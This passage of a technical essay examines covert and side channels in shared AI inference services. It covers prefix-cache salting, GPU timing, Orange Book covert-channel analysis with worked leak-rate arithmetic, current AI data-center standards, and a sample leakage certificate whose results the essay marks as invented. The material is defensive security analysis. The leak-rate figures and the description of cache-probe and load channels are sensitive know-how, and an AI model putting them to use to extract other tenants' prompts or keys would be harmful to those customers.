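**A documented hardware contract.** The contracts and proofs described above are all for CPUs. A contract for a GPU would have to include its clock speed, which in Sun and Xiao's experiment depended on how long the GPU had been idle. It would also have to include the access counters that Nazaraliyev and colleagues discovered by experiment and found to be shared between supposedly separate partitions. Before that discovery, a proof that treated the partitions as isolated could have been wrong about the chip even if it was valid for its model.

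The GPU would need a way to reset shared state or divide it between domains. Resetting it would require an operation like fence.t that covers the GPU's caches, counters and clock and finishes within a known time. If memory is divided by domain and the division includes the model, each domain needs its own copy, because page coloring rules out sharing. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB, so three copies would fill an L40S and leave no room for a KV cache. Sharing the weights may be acceptable for ordinary models, which read nearly all of them at every step whatever the text. It is riskier for mixture-of-experts models and for the token embedding table, because the text determines which experts and rows are read.

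seL4's scheduler gives each domain a fixed turn, whereas a serving engine's scheduler admits requests, splits prompts, evicts cached blocks and restarts interrupted work. A proof for the serving engine must cover all of these operations and show that decisions affecting one tenant don't depend on what another tenant wrote.

Someone would have to prove that the engine's GPU routines are batch-invariant, meaning that a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch. This is easier to prove than any timing property because it concerns only the values computed. The proof has to cover the compiled code, because a compiler may reorder additions, which can change floating-point results.

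A timing-predictable AI accelerator would help with the first two parts. Lau and colleagues show what its specification might look like. Their processor has a multiplier that finishes early if either number is zero, and the specification allows its timing to depend on whether that happens but on nothing else about the numbers. An AI accelerator that skipped zeros in the same way would reveal something about the text it processes. One whose timing depended only on the size of the computation would satisfy the assumption behind Sun and Xiao's theorems. None of the proofs described here is for such a chip. Lau and colleagues also don't yet know how to extend their proofs to hardware whose parts run on different clocks, which is a further obstacle for a large accelerator.

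Predictable hardware would make cache hits easier to see, because a hit would always save exactly the same amount of time. But it would also let the provider pad each step with almost no margin, so the time saved by a hit would cover the padding for much longer.

### The smallest part to prove first

The smallest useful proof that someone could write now would probably cover the code that looks up, stores and evicts blocks in a salted prefix cache. This is a judgement, since none of the works described here attempts such a proof. The theorem would compare two runs in which one trust domain's texts differ but have the same lengths and repeat in the same places. It would show that every other domain gets the same hits in both runs and the engine evicts the same blocks at the same points.

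This is a statement about stored data, so proving it requires no GPU contract and no clock. The proof would have to assume that different blocks never have the same hash and that the gateway supplies the right salt. seL4's developers completed this kind of proof for storage channels in 2013. Because the seL4 proofs are so large, a provider would do better to rewrite this code as a small separate component than to verify a whole engine.

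Such a proof would cover every sequence of requests, retries and evictions, including those that no test triggers. It would also have to account for every place where the engine keeps cached blocks. The secondary store that left the salt out of its keys would have to be either in the model, which would make the proof fail, or on the list of assumptions, where a certifier could see it. Even with the proof, other tenants could still observe the load and the length of answers.

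## Writing a certificate that can be defended

A certifier should claim only what the tests and proofs support, in words that a customer can check. The US Defense Department worked on this problem in the 1980s, when it began rating operating systems that held secrets at several classification levels for users with different clearances. It published its criteria, the Orange Book, in 1983 and made them a department standard in 1985.

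### Three thresholds from the 1980s

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a channel's rate "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device ran. The guideline accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, because every multilevel system has some slow channels that would cost a lot to close. It also recommends that, wherever possible, administrators be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so they can detect and respond to serious leaks.

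These figures were only advice. The binding rules for the three highest classes of system set out what the developer had to do. For class B2, the developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Class B3 extended this requirement to timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods.

### Identify, estimate, handle, test

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) includes the example of a covert channel in Secure Xenix, a UNIX system with a fixed-size table of open files. The sender either opens a file, which takes the last free entry in the table, or leaves that entry free. The receiver then tries to open a file, and reads failure as a one and success as a zero.

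To identify covert channels, the developer lists every variable that processes share and the system calls that can change or reveal it. Each combination of a variable, a call that changes it and a call that reveals it is a potential channel. The developer then looks for a realistic way to use each one, because some can't carry a signal. An evaluator must be able to repeat the search and get the same results. The center also recommended searching the source code, because searching only the documentation can miss channels.

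To estimate the rate, the developer assumes there is no noise and only the sender and receiver are running. In the example, sending a one takes 18 ms if the table is full and 30 ms if it isn't. Sending a zero takes 18.4 ms if the table is full and 18.2 ms if it isn't. These times average 21.15 ms, so a sender that uses ones and zeros equally often sends 1,000/21.15, or 47.3, bits per second.

The sender can do slightly better by using the faster signals more often. Over long periods, the number of different messages that fit into *t* milliseconds grows like *x*^*t*, where *x* is the largest solution of

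(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−(18.4 + 30).

This gives *x* ≈ 1.0336. The capacity is log₂ *x*, about 0.0476 bits per millisecond or 47.6 bits per second.

A second example in the guide is also wrong. The sender signals by putting a file into a directory or leaving it empty, and the receiver tries to delete the directory. The stated maximum is 0.512 bits per second, but the simpler method, which uses ones and zeros equally often, already gives 0.572. Solving the guide's equation gives about 0.74. A reader can find this mistake only because the guide includes the individual timings, and this is a good reason to publish the measurements behind a certificate.

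The center described three ways to handle a channel. The developer can eliminate it, for instance by giving each security level its own share of the table. The developer can also slow it down with noise or delays. A delay that applies only when the table is full hardly affects honest users, who rarely fill it. Finally, the developer can audit the channel and rely on the risk of detection to deter people from using it. Auditing works poorly if a signal looks like normal activity, as a probe of a prefix cache does.

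Finally, testers measure the real system to check that the fix works. They have to record the hardware, the memory and cache sizes and the initial state, because the same test can give a different rate on a machine with less memory.

Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* reports that developers used the automated search tools only a few times, because the tools analyzed formal specifications and programmers didn't like writing them. Some tools also reported channels that didn't exist. The table of shared variables was more popular, partly because people could fill it in from a list of commands. The limits on channel rates were never requirements, and the government kept revising them.

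Millen also thought the thresholds had aged badly. The limit of 100 bits per second was based on teletype terminals, and some hardware channels that carry thousands of bits per second are almost unavoidable. Yet even a channel of 1 bit per second can leak a 512-bit encryption key in under nine minutes. Millen reports that when Bob Morris was asked at a workshop whether anyone really uses covert channels, he said yes and gave no details.

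### What replaced the Orange Book

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. Under its optional requirements on "illicit information flows", a product must limit the capacity of these flows to a stated maximum, eliminate some or all of them, or monitor them. The standard doesn't set the maximum, so whoever writes the requirements for a product has to choose one.

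CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the control on covert channels from SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control requires an organization to look for potential storage channels, timing channels or both, and to estimate their maximum bandwidth. Optional additions cover testing which channels an attacker can exploit, reducing their bandwidth to a value the organization chooses, and measuring that bandwidth in the working system. SC-31 isn't in NIST's Low, Moderate or High baseline, the standard sets of controls for systems of different importance, so a provider can meet even the High baseline without analyzing covert channels.

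Standards for AI data centers are less developed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report drawing on input from 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, AI labs and data-center operators either treat their infrastructure like an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls.

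Two drafts from 2026 address parts of this gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) proposes controls that might protect AI companies from the most capable governments. Machines that hold the most valuable models would sit in isolated enclaves, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit applies to everything that leaves, so it also caps any covert channel across the boundary. The draft doesn't include SC-31, but it mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, and according to the draft, SL5 also requires most controls from existing high-security baselines. The design has no publicly accessible parts, so it doesn't describe a service that outside customers share.

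The second draft, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), lists leakage between tenants and side-channel attacks among the threats to shared AI infrastructure. It is meant as groundwork for later security guidelines. No finished standard for AI data centers appears to require covert-channel analysis yet, so a certifier has to choose the method and justify the limits.

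### Why one threshold can't serve every secret

The National Computer Security Center acknowledged in 1993 that its limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second didn't rest on any specific policy. It gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

In one example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a whole key in under 11 minutes. The center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before the attacker has all of it.

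The other system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland, each about 2.1 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks one image every three and a half minutes, or less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. The center called this threat negligible. That is reasonable for pictures of crops, but it would not be for a collection in which leaking a single image could do harm.

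The table applies the same arithmetic to secrets that an AI provider might hold. The prompt is 3,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token. The rate in the last column is well above any of the Orange Book's thresholds.

| Secret | 0.1 bits/s | 1 bit/s | 100 bits/s | 25,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to one yes-or-no question | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds | Instant |
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
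| Prompt of 12 kB | 11 days | 27 hours | 16 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 10 years |

The acceptable leak rate depends on the size of the secret. A rate that the Orange Book would call high is harmless for a terabyte of weights, but a key can leak within an hour at a rate it would accept without an audit. IAPS describes model weights as uniquely defensible because of their size, which is also why Thiergart and colleagues can protect them by limiting how fast data can leave. Such a limit wouldn't protect a short description of how a company trains its models. Even for weights, the limit has to cover every channel out of the system. A terabyte would take about two days to leak through the 44-megabit-per-second channel that Han and Talbot built between two GPU programs.

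The center left the final limits to the officials who approved a system for a particular site, because they knew what the system would process. An AI provider is in a position similar to the center's, since it rarely knows what its customers' prompts are worth. I think a certificate should therefore report leakage rates and let each customer decide whether those rates are acceptable.

### Four forms of claim

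A certifier can make four kinds of claim, which need different evidence and fail in different ways.

| Claim | Evidence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attack works | Published attacks, adapted to the service and repeated | Days or weeks of work | Someone finds a new attack, or the testers adapted an old one badly |
| Measured leakage is below a bound | Many recorded trials, with the analysis fixed in advance | About a week of trials per setting for an advantage of 0.01 | A better analysis finds more in the same recordings, or conditions change |
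| Customers use separate resources | A list of every component and who uses it | Lost sharing, from some cache reuse to most of a machine | The list omits a shared component |
| A proof rules out the leak | A machine-checked proof and its assumptions | Years of expert work for a large system | An assumption is false, or the model omits a channel |

The first claim can be useful if the certificate names the attacks and the date, but it can't support a general statement that the service is secure, as KVGov's random delays show.

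Measured advantages and capacities need equally careful wording. They show only what the testers' methods achieved, so a certificate should name those methods instead of just stating that "leakage is below 0.01".

Some bounds, such as the earlier limit on stream durations and the outbound speed limit in the SL5 draft, don't depend on how clever the attacker is. These bounds follow from the design, so testers only have to check that the system enforces them. A certifier should prefer them to measured bounds wherever the design is practical for the provider.

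Separation is the easiest claim for a customer to understand and for an outsider to disprove, since finding a single shared component disproves it. NVIDIA's GPU partitions were found to share access counters, and one secondary cache store left the salt out of its keys. Attestation can help show that a machine is running the expected software, but it doesn't show which hardware that machine shares with others.

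Of the four, only a proof covers attacks nobody has thought of, if they use channels included in the proof's model. It also takes the longest, as the unfinished work on time protection in seL4 shows. For a serving engine, a certifier can combine a proof or code review of one small component with tests of the whole system.

### A sample certificate

The certificate below is an example, with an invented service and invented results. It covers an ordinary shared service that uses cache salts, and it combines a claim of separation with a measured bound.

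| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | (1) No request reuses cached data from another trust domain. (2) The attacks listed in the annex have a one-shot advantage of at most 0.02 at detecting whether another domain recently sent a given text. |
| Observers | Other customers, with up to 20 accounts that together send at most 100 + *t* requests in any *t* seconds. |
| Outputs covered | The text of answers, the arrival time of every token, usage records, bills, headers, error messages and refusals. |
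| Configuration | One model without expert routing. One engine build, identified by its hash, with all settings listed. One type of GPU, which runs no other programs. A salt for each trust domain in every caching layer. No semantic cache or shared drafting datastore. A router that ignores the content of requests. |
| Evidence | Review of all code that stores or looks up cached blocks. 20,000 trials per world at each of nine combinations of load and text length. Analysts also found a planted leak with an advantage of 0.02. |
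| Bound | An advantage of 0.02 for one probe of one text, at 95% confidence. In 180,000 trials with the text in the cache, no observer received cached tokens from another domain, so the rate is below 1 in 60,000 at the same confidence. |
| Assumptions | The gateway assigns the right salts. Relays send a separate key for each of their customers. Customers fix the length of their outputs, and the content of an answer doesn't affect their later requests. Different blocks never have the same hash. |
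| Known open channel | Customers can observe the load on a machine. A cooperating sender transmitted 4 bits per second this way, and a better one may be faster. |
| Exclusions | Observers on the network, the operator, programs planted in the service or in a customer's software, people who share a key, and anything that the length of an answer reveals. |
| Expiry | 90 days after the last test. |
| Events that require a new review | A change to the engine, model, GPU, driver, router, salts, rate limits or billing fields. A new caching layer. A new attack on any listed component. A failed daily check, in which two test accounts try to read each other's cache entries. |

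At ten seconds per trial, these tests would take 42 days on one machine or just under five days on nine. Many providers update their engines more often than every 90 days, so they would need to automate the tests and run them before each release. A provider that can't do this could certify only the first claim and repeat the code review after each change.

The first claim provides most of the assurance, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's method. The second is a check for leaks that the reviewers overlooked, such as an unlisted cache. Customers can't use the second claim's 0.02 in Sun and Xiao's formula for the chance of guessing a secret, because that formula needs a limit that holds for every possible attack.

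The provider shouldn't call this document a certificate of the absence of covert channels, because it reports that a cooperating sender succeeded. At 4 bits per second, that sender could leak a 256-bit key in 64 seconds. By the Orange Book's guideline, the channel is too fast to accept without further measures but well below the rate classed as high. I would still include the figure, because a customer with reason to fear a planted program needs it to choose between this service and a dedicated machine.

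The exclusions are broad, and they remove much of the protection for many chat customers. Few of these customers fix the length of their outputs, for instance. The provider should state the main exclusions wherever it advertises the certificate, so that customers don't have to find them in an annex.

### Strict separation or a bound

The argument for strict separation is that even a one-bit leak can do serious harm. Separation also holds up better over time, as the record of Spectre fixes suggests. For example, a new way of measuring cache hits doesn't matter if one customer's requests can't hit another's cache entries.

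But separation can be expensive, and it is rarely complete. The National Computer Security Center warned that dividing memory into fixed shares wastes whatever some users leave idle. A customer that needs only 5% of a dedicated GPU's capacity pays for twenty times as much as it uses. Even a dedicated GPU may share a network or a memory system with other machines. A provider that promised zero leakage through every component would probably have to withdraw the promise after the next study of hardware leaks.

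MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors verifying what a rival state's data center is doing can make the defenses vastly cheaper by accepting low leakage rates. A few thousand bits per second, it says, are useless for one common way of training a model across several sites. The argument works because that adversary has to move a lot of data. It applies equally well to the theft of model weights, but not to the theft of prompts, where a few bits may be all the attacker wants.

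I think most shared services should separate content strictly, then measure and disclose any leakage that remains. Salts prevent cache hits between customers, and in the earlier example they required about 10% more GPUs. Hiding the load as well would cost far more, and most customers don't need it. This approach is weakest against planted programs, which can use an otherwise harmless load signal to send keys. Customers can reduce that risk by keeping keys out of any software that also talks to the model. The center gave similar advice in the satellite example, suggesting that trusted software process the most sensitive details separately.

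The center also described a compromise for computers with several processors. Any programs can normally run at the same time, but administrators can switch on a second mode in which programs run together only if they have the same security level. A serving engine could similarly offer a mode in which each step contains requests from a single trust domain. As with seL4's approach, each domain's turn would need a fixed length, and the mode would suit only customers with enough traffic to fill their own batches.
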